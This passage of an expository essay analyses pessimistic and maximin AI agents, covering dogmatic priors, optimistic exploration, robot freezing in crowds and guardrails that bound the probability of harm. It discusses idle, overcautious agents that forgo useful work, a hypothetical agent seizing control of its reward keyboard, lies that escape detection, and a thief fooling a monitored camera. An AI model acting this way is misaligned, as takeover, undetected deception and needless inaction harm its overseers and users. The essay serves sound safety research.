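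A single trial could refute μ_E. Assuming that real rewards always exceed some fixed positive amount, the first reward after E would show that μ_E was false. But the agent will not run that trial. If the mentor opens the valve instead and nothing bad happens, μ_E is refuted, but the evidence is still consistent with a world in which rewards stop the second time the valve opens, or the first time the agent itself opens it. A plain worst-case agent considers all of these variants. If the prior favours simpler worlds, most of them have little weight, and an agent with β below 1 can leave out the lightest ones.

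The construction can also count against the null action. If a pump has been running since the agent was switched on, stopping it would be unprecedented, so a model can fit all the past evidence and still predict a bad outcome from stopping. The agent sticks to what has been done before, which makes it idle only where idleness is the precedent. A designer should therefore look at what happened before the agent took over, as well as at the payoffs.

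The bad twins can cause this trouble only if the agent's set of worlds contains them. Cohen and Hutter's set does, because it includes every world that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. Their proof works for any set that contains, for each of its worlds and each event of concern, the version of that world in which rewards stop after the event. A small hand-written list such as Good, Mixed and Bad may not contain these versions, but it may also leave out the actual world.

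### No action, no evidence

Suppose the agent in the running example makes its choice 100 times, the world stays the same throughout, and the agent sees each payoff. Waiting yields 10 in Good, Mixed and Bad alike, so 99 rounds of waiting rule out none of them. One Trial would identify the world, since it yields 30 in Good, 20 in Mixed and 8 in Bad.

| Policy over 100 rounds | Good | Mixed | Bad | Floor |
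|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trial once, then the best action | 9,930 | 5,960 | 998 | 998 |
| Build first, then the best action | 10,000 | 6,000 | 990 | 990 |

A maximin agent that plans all 100 rounds in advance still waits every time. It can predict that one Trial would provide all the information it needs, but it judges the Trial by its result in Bad, the one world where that information is worthless because waiting is already the right choice. It gives up 8,930 in Good to save 2 in Bad. A longer future increases the forgone gain but doesn't change the decision. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments that Gaskett published in 2003, in which learners with this extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

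An agent that makes the opposite assumption explores. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes one for a finite list of deterministic worlds. Of the worlds consistent with its observations, the agent assumes it is in the one where it could earn the most, and follows the best policy for that world. When an observation contradicts that world, the agent deletes every world the observation rules out and chooses again from the rest. In the running example, it assumes Good and builds. If the payoff is 60, only Mixed is left and it keeps building. If the payoff is 0, only Bad is left and it waits from then on. The last row of the table gives its totals.

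They prove that if the actual world is on the list, the agent acts optimally from some point on. The list is finite, so contradictions must stop. After the last one, the agent earns exactly what its assumed world predicted. That amount was the highest achievable in any consistent world, so it is at least as much as the agent could earn in the actual one. The assumed world may still be false, but the mistake no longer lowers what the agent earns.

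The bound on the number of bad steps grows in proportion to the number of worlds on the list. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward is worth 90 per cent of the one before, the best possible total is 10. With three worlds on the list, the agent's prospects then fall short of the best available by more than 1 on at most 69 steps.

An optimist that overrates an action takes it and corrects its estimate from the result, but a pessimist that underrates an action doesn't take it, so its estimate remains uncorrected.

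Optimism is only safe if the agent can recover from what it tries. If building in Bad left the agent with 0 in every later round, the optimist's total there would fall from 990 to 0. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, admit that guarantees like theirs don't ensure good results, because they only compare the agent with the best it can still do. An agent that has destroyed itself meets that standard because it can no longer do any better.

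An agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some world, then choose optimistically among the rest. But if one action leads to the highest reward forever and another to the lowest, and the agent doesn't know which is which, this rule eliminates both, and the agent has to reconsider them anyway.

### How a prior can freeze an ordinary Bayesian

An agent that maximises expected reward can fail to explore, just as a pessimistic agent can. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior gives some weight to every world that a computer could simulate. The prior therefore includes the true world, as long as that world is computable.

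Leike and Hutter show how to build what they call a dogmatic prior for any policy a computer could carry out, including "do nothing". They start with AIXI's original prior and add one heavily weighted world. This world matches the original prior's predictions as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, rewards drop to zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

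The hell-world and the original prior get weights in the ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the hell-world has about 99 per cent of the weight. This ratio stays the same while the agent follows the policy, for the same reason that c_E stayed constant. Departing from the policy earns no reward in the hell-world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, an agent that expects a tenth of the possible reward from doing nothing will keep doing nothing, even if acting would earn it much more.

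A dogmatic prior can make an agent do worse than chance. If a policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy does the same, while random guessing would get half the bits right. The agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but never learns about the alternatives.

Leike and Hutter also apply their result to a measure of machine intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, weighted by a prior. With a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

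Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), builds the dogmatic prior by giving every world a twin that sends the agent to hell if it departs from the chosen policy. The twin gets much more weight than the original, because it takes a heavy twin to deter an agent that maximises expected reward. A twin with a thousandth of the original's weight can deter Cohen and Hutter's agent.

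Some Bayesian agents are immune to dogmatic priors. An agent that cares only about the next reward ignores the threat of a later hell, so it still learns to predict sequences. Agents can also avoid the problem if every world they consider is a Markov decision process (the next state depends only on the current state and action) in which they can always return to any state. Such worlds contain no traps, and the value of the agent's policy approaches the best available if the agent's planning horizon also grows without limit over time. Discounting the future at a fixed rate, however mild, doesn't meet that condition.

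The usual remedy elsewhere is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a world at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were the true one. If the hell-world above has 99 per cent of the weight, about one draw in a hundred would let the agent depart from its policy. But an agent that explores regardless of what it expects may enter a real trap. Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp, one such exploring agent, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

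### What each agent needs in order to freeze

A plain worst-case agent never acts if the null action has the highest worst-case value and nothing the agent observes while idle can rule out the worlds that make this so. This holds however improbable those worlds are.

The weight of the bad world matters to Cohen and Hutter's agent, but the size of the forgone gain doesn't. An agent with β = 0.95 always considers a bad twin that has more than 5 per cent of the weight. It may ignore a bad twin that has 0.1 per cent of the weight if heavier worlds already cover 95 per cent.

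An agent that maximises expected payoff weighs the probability of a bad world against its possible gains. In a single round of the running example, it waited only if it put the probability of Bad at about 89 per cent or higher. Over 100 rounds, one Trial loses 2 in Bad and otherwise gains about 7,467 on average, if the probabilities of Good and Mixed stay in the ratio 60 to 35. The agent then waits only if it puts the probability of Bad above about 99.97 per cent. A longer future makes this agent more willing to explore, except where one wrong step would end all later rewards.

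An optimistic agent waits only when there is no world consistent with its experience in which acting is worth more than waiting. That can happen because experience has ruled out the worlds where acting is better, or because the designer never included them in the list of possible worlds.

A designer can narrow down why an agent is idle by giving it results from outside, such as a mentor's trials. If the agent in the running example learns that someone else's Trial yielded 30, Good is the only possible world left and the agent builds, so it had lacked only experience. If it still waits after a long run of good results, the designer should look for a world that is consistent with those results but in which acting still falls below the null action's floor. In the example with 100 trials, that world could be q = 0.01. In Cohen and Hutter's setting, it could be one where rewards stop the first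 time the agent acts for itself.

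## How to judge whether the inaction is a fault

An agent that waits may be badly designed, or it may be right that no available action is worth the risk. A single decision to wait looks the same in both cases, so a designer has to look at the whole policy. The most obvious likely fault is a degenerate shutdown policy, which takes the null action whatever the agent observes and so makes the agent no more useful than a switched-off machine.

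Even a degenerate policy is sometimes correct. If a program must never launch a missile without a human order, its designers want it to do nothing without that order, whatever its sensors detect. To tell whether inaction is a fault, a designer can ask whether the policy responds to evidence, whether inaction is safe, whether gains above the floor are worth little, and whether users can accept an agent that does nothing.

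### Does the policy respond to evidence?

The designer can test the agent on invented histories. In the running example, news of a good Trial makes the agent build, so its policy is not degenerate, but the agent with 100 free trials has a degenerate policy because no result makes it switch. The histories should be ones the agent could plausibly meet. An agent that would act only after a million good results, but will see only a dozen, is idle in practice.

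In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen, who designed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, describes a version that can be unable to act at first but begin acting as data come in. A second learning program, the adversary, chooses the world-model in which the agent trains. It looks for a model that gives the agent low rewards but fits the agent's past data almost as well as the best one available. Cohen grants that the agent can't act if the adversary has a plausible bad outcome for every action. More data about actions that turned out well will make some of those outcomes implausible.

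A small calculation shows how this could work. Take the new option with an unknown success rate q again, and a status quo that succeeds half the time. Define a model's loss as the sum, over all results so far, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each. Let the adversary exceed the lowest possible loss by at most 5. After n successes in a row the best model is q = 1, with a loss of 0, so the adversary may pick any q for which −n ln q is at most 5. The lowest such rate is

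$$q_{\min}=e^{-5/n}$$

This value is 0.49 after seven successes, so the agent keeps the status quo. It rises to 0.54 after eight, so the agent switches, and reaches 0.95 after a hundred. Unlike the plain maximin agent's adversary, this one has to give up models that fit the data badly.

Nate Soares complains in *Knightian uncertainty* that a maximin agent has to play defensively forever, however favorable its environment turns out to be. He is right about agents that can't rule out bad worlds on any evidence, but not about every agent that assumes the worst.

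### Is inaction safe in the worlds the agent considers?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem for the precautionary principle in health and environmental law. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he attacks a strong version of the principle, under which regulators must regulate an activity whenever it might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation can also do harm. Strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous ones off the market, but it also delays useful ones for patients who need them now. The principle therefore forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people find it usable only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest.

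Maximin avoids the contradiction because it compares worst cases instead of forbidding every action that has a bad one, so in a finite table at least one action is always permitted. The problem returns if a designer assigns minus infinity to breaking too many prohibitions. If every action, including waiting, could break one of them in some world, every worst case is minus infinity and the rule gives no guidance.

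Sunstein's point about overlooked risks applies fully to maximin, though. A designer who lists ten ways acting could go wrong, but assigns Wait a constant value of 10, has settled the answer before the agent computes anything. Soares similarly points out that a person can decline a bookmaker's bet, but an agent facing a decision can't avoid choosing. Stalling and gathering more information are also actions, and the agent has to weigh their results like those of any other action.

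### The freezing robot

Robotics has a well-studied case of unwanted inaction. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot crossing a dense crowd. Once the surroundings are complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People get through the same crowds, so a usable path typically exists.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions of where people will walk can't cure a robot's inaction in a crowd. Suppose the robot has a perfect prediction of everyone's path and treats those paths as fixed. It scores each route by its length plus penalties for collisions, and lower scores are better. As more people enter a floor of fixed size, their paths fill it, and even the best route's score rises without limit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. A simple planner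 predicts each person's path separately, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, until the possible positions cover the whole floor. Many engineers therefore tried to sharpen the predictions.

This robot minimises expected cost, so it is not a worst-case agent. It freezes because its model leaves out the fact that people step aside. A maximin agent with the same model could freeze for the same reason, and its designer would need to correct the model rather than the maximin rule.

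Trautman's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. He starts from a separate prediction for each of them, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment. At a distance d the factor is

$$1-\alpha\,e^{-d^{2}/2h^{2}}$$

where h sets how close is too close and α is just below 1. The factor is nearly 0 for a collision and nearly 1 for a pair far apart, so the likeliest combinations are those in which everyone makes room. The robot follows its own part of the likeliest one. If somebody fails to give way, the observations come to outweigh the expectation and the robot goes round.

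Trautman first tried this on a video of pedestrians in Zurich, giving each planner the start and goal of a real pedestrian. Over ten runs, the pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels, the cooperative planner's averaged 370, and those of a planner that expected no cooperation averaged 403. People in a recording can't react to a robot, so he moved to a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to cross six metres of floor. The study took 488 runs, including some with a human driver. If a collision looked imminent, a monitor stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

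| Planner | Runs attempted | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner that expected no cooperation often kept away from people by creeping along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them, so its evasions made it less safe. Another planner, which only reacted to what was around it, made no real progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre and waited until the crowd thinned.

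These figures need some caution because Trautman both designed the cooperative planners and decided, as monitor, when to stop the robot. But a gap between 63 and 19 per cent is hard to explain by the monitor's judgement alone. All three planners in the table also failed most of the time above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder.

Newer planners cope with denser crowds, at least in simulation. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, put up to 21 simulated pedestrians in an arena three metres square, or 2.33 per square metre. With 21 pedestrians, a standard geometric planner that was given everyone's true position and velocity reached its goal without a collision in 74.8 per cent of runs, and it froze more as the crowd grew. A policy they had trained with 11 to 16 pedestrians did so in 86.4 per cent and spent less than 1 per cent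 of its time frozen.

Zhang and colleagues achieved part of that gain by scaling down the robot's training penalty for coming near people when many people were nearby. Without the scaling, success with 21 pedestrians fell to 80.4 per cent. So a penalty that adds up over every neighbour can make a crowded room look worse than it is. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot instead picks a group of pedestrians going its way and follows them. The paper reports less freezing in tests on recorded and simulated crowds, and the robot has also run in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

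A robot that stands still in a cafeteria mostly wastes time, but if the same robot stops halfway across a road, doing nothing may be the most dangerous action it has. The designer therefore needs a separate payoff for freezing in each situation where the agent might freeze.

### Are gains above the floor worth little?

Even if inaction is safe, it may be a poor choice if the agent gives up something valuable. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, someone living in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Harsanyi sets aside other ways of dying, so the worst result is death if the person takes the Chicago job and dull work if they stay in New York. Maximin therefore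 requires the New York job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi adds that people who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

His target was John Rawls, who had appealed to maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when arguing about which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. But Rawls did not recommend the rule for choices in general. Following the economist William Fellner, he said it suits situations with three features:

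1. The chooser has reason to discount any estimate of the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the floor that maximin secures.
3. The other options have possible results that the chooser could hardly accept.

The flight to Chicago has only the last of these three features. Accident records give a fair estimate of the risk, and most people care a great deal about having a better job. Harsanyi's example is a good reason not to use maximin everywhere, a limit Rawls already accepted. It doesn't show that the rule is wrong where all three features are present.

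How little would the gains have to matter? In the running example, count each unit above Wait's 10 as worth only k units, and each unit below 10 at its full value. At the stated probabilities, with Bad at 0.05, the expected values are

$$\text{Wait}=10,\qquad \text{Trial}=9.9+15.5k,\qquad \text{Build}=9.5+71.5k$$

An agent that maximises expected value waits only if k is below about 1/155, meaning that it cares at least 155 times as much about a loss as about a gain of the same size. If the probability of Bad is 0.5 and the probabilities of Good and Mixed keep their ratio, k need only be below about 1/8. It is hard to believe that most users care almost nothing about gains, so the case for waiting depends heavily on not knowing that Bad is rare.

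The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a limited form of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that choosing by the worst case is reasonable when those conditions hold and the threats are realistic, so a far-fetched disaster isn't enough to rule out a policy. He thinks there is a reasonable case for treating climate change this way. This is a better principle for a designer to aim for than the one Sunstein attacks, because it gives conditions to check. But the conditions are all matters of degree, and it's hard to see how anyone could decide which threats are realistic without at least a rough estimate of their probability, which is the kind of estimate Rawls's chooser has reason to discount.

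Other theories besides maximin also turn down great gains to avoid slight risks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020), a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by a tenth of a per cent, so refusing seems timid. But after 50,000 swaps the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

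Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs has one of three defects. Under a reckless theory, any sure good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something vast enough. Under a timid theory, some payoff is so good that no better payoff, however enormous, justifies even a slightly lower chance of winning. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

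Maximising expected value does not avoid the problem. Suppose n extra years are worth n/(n + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. After accepting four swaps, the agent holds a ticket for 10,000 years, worth just over 0.999 if it works. Another swap would cut the chance by a further tenth of a per cent, so even an endless life would be worth at most 0.999 on the same scale. That is less than the current ticket, so the agent refuses every further swap.

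A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence against maximin. Changing the odds is a more telling test. If the next swap cut the chance by only one part in a billion, this agent would accept it, but a maximin agent that treats "the ticket fails" as a separate world would still refuse the first swap. Beckstead and Thomas also find an upper limit on value hard to believe for some goods, such as saving lives, where many more seems much better. A designer who claims that gains above the floor don't matter needs a stronger argument when the gains are of that kind.

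### Can the users live with an agent that does nothing?

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen argues that an agent hampered by too much pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. The users lose the work they hoped for, but they can add data or lower the pessimism and try again. An agent that is too bold may leave them no second attempt. This argument seems right if the users can do without the agent in the meantime.

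The case for inaction is much less convincing where people depend on the agent. If a program controls the gates of a dam, doing nothing during a storm may be catastrophic. One reader of the online post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent remarked that extreme circumstances cannot move this kind of conservative agent to extreme action. Emergencies often require someone to do something unprecedented. The design lets a mentor step in, so the objection is strongest when the mentor is slow or absent.

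The agent may also never be useful enough to be worth having. In the same post, Cohen wrote that he was unsure how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and he expects it to be less likely to outdo a human. Owners of a safe but useless agent will be tempted to lower its pessimism until it does something, and if they do, its inaction will only have postponed a dangerous failure.

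Cohen answers that useful safety may take much less pessimism than the proof requires. Suppose an agent thinks its rewards could depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If it mostly believes the keyboard hypothesis, it has a reason to seize control of the keyboard and of anything else that might get in the way. A pessimistic agent that also considers the satisfaction hypothesis expects a takeover to displease the operators, so the plan's worst-case value is low at best.

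For this, the agent only has to keep the satisfaction hypothesis among the worlds it considers. If that hypothesis has a fifth of the weight, any β above 0.8 is enough, whereas the proof needed a β within one millionth of 1 in the earlier example. The gap is encouraging, but Cohen offers the argument as an intuition. It also protects only against plans that are already bad under a hypothesis with fairly high weight. Cohen says that the agent is too demanding to run, so nobody can yet measure where it would stop being useful.

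### Pessimism without passivity

The graceful-failure argument assumes that an overly pessimistic agent does too little. Soares's Game of Drawers shows that a maximin agent can be reckless instead. The agent must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces.

| Choice | In Box 1 | In Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 |
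| Drawer B | Gain $2 | Gain $10 |

Drawer A has an expected payoff of $3 in Box 1 and $5 in Box 2, so its floor is $3, while drawer B's floor is $2. The maximin agent therefore picks drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, although drawer B was certain to make a profit. Adding a null action that pays $0 wouldn't help, because $0 is below both floors.

This happens because the agent is pessimistic only about which box it faces. It treats the odds inside each box as known and averages over them. An agent that used a single probability for the boxes would choose drawer A only if it thought Box 1 was more than five-sixths likely. The maximin rule protects the agent only against the kinds of uncertainty that the designer includes in the minimum. If the designer listed "the gamble loses" as a separate world, drawer A's worst-case value would drop to −1,000 and the maximin agent would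 choose drawer B.

Soares concludes that maximin is a poor way to make an agent cautious, and that its utilities should reflect the caution instead. He compares a sure $100 with a gamble on a thousand-sided die that costs $898 if it lands on 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The gamble is better on average by a tenth of a cent, but he would take the $100, because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollars would please him. If the same numbers measured utility, with the pain of losing already counted, he would take the gamble.

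That works well for the drawers, where the odds inside each box are known and the trouble is the size of the loss. It helps less if someone doesn't trust the probabilities. Soares would have that person treat the doubt as ordinary uncertainty, widen the error bars and still maximise expected utility. He concedes that maximin may be a useful habit for people, since they tend to be overconfident. A designer who suspects that a program is overconfident too could use maximin for the same reason, though this justifies it as a correction for bad estimates and not as an ideal.

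A pessimistic agent might also destroy things to improve its worst-case outcome. Suppose it considers a world in which a hidden enemy can turn any spare energy against it. Keeping the energy is worth 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one, while burning it is worth 0.3 in both. A maximin agent therefore burns the energy, because doing so raises its worst case from 0 to 0.3. This failure is active destruction, and users are unlikely to consider it graceful.

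One reply is that spending resources to guard against bad outcomes is ordinary insurance, which is sensible if the threat is real. Another is that the agent can weigh the two worlds by probability and assume the worst only about what remains unknown within each, in which case it keeps the energy whenever it thinks the normal world is more than 30 per cent likely. If the enemy gives any warning, the agent may do better still by keeping the energy until the first sign of trouble and burning it then. If the enemy can ruin everything whatever the agent does, the agent has no reason to burn anything. Plain maximin doesn't use probabilities, so it can't weigh the two worlds this way, and its designer has to decide whether the agent should consider the hostile world at all.

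## Narrowing what the agent is pessimistic about

The agent that burned its spare energy did so because its worst-case calculation included one hostile world. Its designer could keep maximin but shorten the list of worlds the agent considers. The designer could instead keep the whole list and have the agent assume the worst about only one question, such as whether an action will injure someone, and judge everything else by averages.

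### Keeping only the heaviest worlds

Designers rarely know enough to rule out worlds themselves, so Cohen and Hutter have the agent choose which worlds to keep based on their weights. At every step, the agent updates the weights, adds worlds from heaviest to lightest until their combined weight exceeds β, and applies maximin to that set.

The running example has weights of 0.60 for Good, 0.35 for Mixed and 0.05 for Bad.

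| β | Worlds kept | Floor of Wait | Floor of Trial | Floor of Build | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | Good | 10 | 30 | 100 | Build |
| From 0.60 to just under 0.95 | Good, Mixed | 10 | 20 | 60 | Build |
| From 0.95 to just under 1 | Good, Mixed, Bad | 10 | 8 | 0 | Wait |

An agent with β = 0.90 therefore builds, and one with β = 0.96 waits. No value of β makes the agent choose Trial, so a designer who raises β a little to make the agent slightly more careful can end up with one that only waits.

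The rule also depends on how finely the designer describes the worlds. Suppose Mixed is split into ten versions with the same payoffs, each with a weight of 0.035. Bad now ranks second, so an agent with β = 0.90 keeps it and waits, although its beliefs about the payoffs have not changed. It makes sense to merge worlds that differ only in irrelevant details before setting β.

Unlike a plain worst-case agent, this one can stop considering a world that the evidence has made unlikely. If evidence cuts Bad's weight to 0.025, the other two worlds together weigh 0.975, which is above β = 0.96, so the agent drops Bad and builds. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as the agent gains experience, the predictions of all the worlds it keeps converge on the true world's predictions for the policy it follows. Any lasting disagreement is about things the agent doesn't do, which is where forgone gains come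 from.

### How high β has to be

The right β depends on the designer's aim. A modest aim is to make the floor a real guarantee, which requires the true world to stay among the kept ones. Misleading early observations can lower its weight, but the probability that the weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. A true world that starts at 0.5 therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying above 0.005, in which case β = 0.995 is enough to keep it.

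Preventing unprecedented events takes far more pessimism, because the agent has to keep the true world's bad twin, in which rewards stop after some event E. The bound given earlier implies that the agent avoids being the first to cause E with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true world's starting weight and c is the twin's weight relative to w. If c is one in a million and w is 0.5, 99 per cent assurance requires 1 − β = 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁹. That is a million times smaller than the 0.005 that was enough to keep the true world itself.

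Cohen and Hutter point out that w need not be a serious obstacle. If a mentor acts for a while first, the agent can start from the weights it has learned by then, which may include a large weight on the true world. This doesn't help with c, which stays constant until E happens.

The drawback is that the agent also keeps worlds in which harmless events turn out to be disastrous. Suppose the prior halves a world's weight for every extra binary digit in its shortest description. A c of one in a million then corresponds to about 20 digits. To guard against one disaster that takes 20 digits to describe, the agent must also avoid every harmless novelty with an equally short description, and up to about a million of these can have descriptions of exactly 20 digits.

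The margin for misleading observations makes this worse. As long as the true world's weight stays at 0.5, setting 1 − β to 5 × 10⁻⁹ keeps every twin with c above 10⁻⁸. This allows events with descriptions of up to 26 digits, and up to 67 million events can have descriptions of that length alone.

### Making the rosy models more complex

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests a way to manage with less pessimism. Suppose people have trained an agent by punishing its lies. They want it to consider the possibility that every lie will reduce its reward, but a model in which only detected lies do so fits the training data equally well. Cohen proposes finding training methods that make this second model more complex, so that it loses weight and the model in which every lie reduces reward ranks higher.

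A numerical example shows why this could help. Suppose the rival model starts with 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. Each model also has an absurd variant, with a hundredth of its weight, in which God punishes people who take ferries on Tuesdays (Cohen's example). Then suppose the designers reduce the weights of the rival model and its variant by a factor of 100.

| World | Relative weight before | Relative weight after |
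|---|---|---|
| Only detected lies cost reward | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Same, and ferries bring punishment | 1,000 | 10 |
| All lies cost reward | 100 | 100 |
| Same, and ferries bring punishment | 1 | 1 |

Before the change, the agent needs a β of about 0.999 to include the honest model, but that value also includes a ferry world. After the change, β = 0.95 includes the honest model and neither ferry world, so the agent avoids undetected lies and still takes ferries.

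However, the designers need to know which model they want to weigh down. They can identify it for lying, because they can describe a world where only detected lies matter. If they can't describe the disaster, they can't separate it from harmless novelties of the same complexity, and they again need a very high β. Cohen's suggestion therefore works best for known dangers, but the main attraction of the original proof was that it covered unknown ones.

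### Bad luck and bad estimates

Researchers in reinforcement learning tried extreme pessimism well before the β rule. In 1994 Heger published a worst-case version of Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Heger's learner sets

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

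where γ discounts later rewards. The new estimate can never be higher than the old one. One unlucky result therefore lowers it for good, however many lucky ones follow.

Choosing by the worst case can be sensible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example of Heger's in which one policy returns 311 + 2γ on average but only 44 + 2γ at worst, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. A worst-case agent picks the second policy, which lowers its average return by 1 but raises its worst-case return by 266.

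But Heger's learner was the one whose pessimism did more harm than good in Gaskett's 2003 experiments. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested it in a cliff world with some randomness, where it always took the action with the highest estimate. It probably did poorly because, if every route carries even a slight risk of a fall, every route has the same worst outcome, and the estimates no longer help the learner choose between a wide path and a narrow ledge.

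Gaskett instead proposed a milder assumption, which Cohen and Hutter describe. The learner values an action as if, at each later step, it would take the worst available action with some fixed probability and the best one otherwise. The designer can lower that probability.

Heger's learner assumes the worst about luck, but an agent can instead expect luck to vary and assume the worst only about its estimates of the odds. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed this idea in 2005 for Markov decision processes. Their agents have an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a limit on how wrong that estimate can be. They plan for the worst probabilities within that limit. For example, a robot that estimates it slips on 5 per cent of its steps, give or take 3 points, plans for slipping on 8 per cent. Heger's learner would plan as if it slipped whenever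 slipping would do the most harm.

This is maximin over a credal set, where the error limit determines the set's width. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods assume too much knowledge. The error limit has to hold in every state, including the disastrous ones, so someone must first have observed the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. The objection is strong for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, but weaker for a machine whose failures engineers can study in a simulator or on a test bench.

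The limit is hard to set even with good data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) considers learners that can't collect more data. More pessimism makes them overestimate policies less but underestimate them more. A single parameter, α, sets how pessimistic the learner is, from ignoring its uncertainty to being fully pessimistic. The best setting therefore depends on which error does more harm, and underestimates are the errors that lead to forgone gains.

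### Assuming the worst about one question

All of these methods apply pessimism to the agent's whole payoff, so a small loss can rule out an action just as a catastrophe can. In the running example, the agent chooses Wait over Trial because of a shortfall of 2.

Cohen proposes that the agent be pessimistic about only certain things and risk-neutral (going by expected payoff) about the rest. Given a dataset of truths and lies, for instance, the agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but weigh the possibility of divine anger over ferries by its probability.

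One way to write this is to let H stand for the outcome the designer wants to prevent, I for the worlds the agent considers when it asks about H, and C for the highest acceptable probability of H. The agent then solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i} w_i\,u(a,i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{i\in I} P(H\mid a,i)\le C$$

Suppose H is "the agent wrecks the site", which happens only if it builds in Bad. If the set I includes Bad, the agent rules out Build. It then compares the expected payoffs of the other actions, 25.4 for Trial and 10 for Wait, and chooses Trial. A maximin agent with the same worlds chooses Wait. An agent that is pessimistic only about H still gives up Build's expected payoff of 81, but it no longer turns down Trial to save 2 units.

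Cohen's argument that such an agent won't lie starts with training data where every lie earned the lowest possible return. The adversary that chooses the agent's world-model can then pick one in which lying always earns that minimum. Because the agent trains inside that model, it can try subtle lies that no human has ever had to deal with and be punished for those too. This deters the agent from lying even if the most likely model predicts punishment only for lies that people notice.

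Cohen applies the same reasoning to a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set in 2021. A camera watches a diamond, and designers want to train a program to report whether the diamond is still there. Training might instead produce a program that reports what a person watching the video would believe, and a clever thief could fool that person. He would train several such programs and raise the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. The method fails if they all learn to imitate the person, and it gives false alarms if even one is unreliable.

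Engineers often separate safety from reward in a similar way, by giving the learner a safety cost alongside its reward and limiting the average cost. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, warn that an average can hide terrible results. A policy that has a safety cost of 1 in every run has the same average as one that has a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Their learner therefore estimates the distribution of the safety cost, not just its mean, and is pessimistic about the cost but not the reward.

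The weakness of all these designs is that someone has to choose which question the agent is pessimistic about. An agent that assumes the worst only about lying could still cause a flood without telling a lie. A broader question, such as "will this action cause harm?", covers more dangers, but it also gives the agent more reasons to reject each action.

### Bounding the probability of harm

The broad question is the subject of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They study a guardrail, a program that checks each action another program proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. (A theory here is what this discussion has called a world.)

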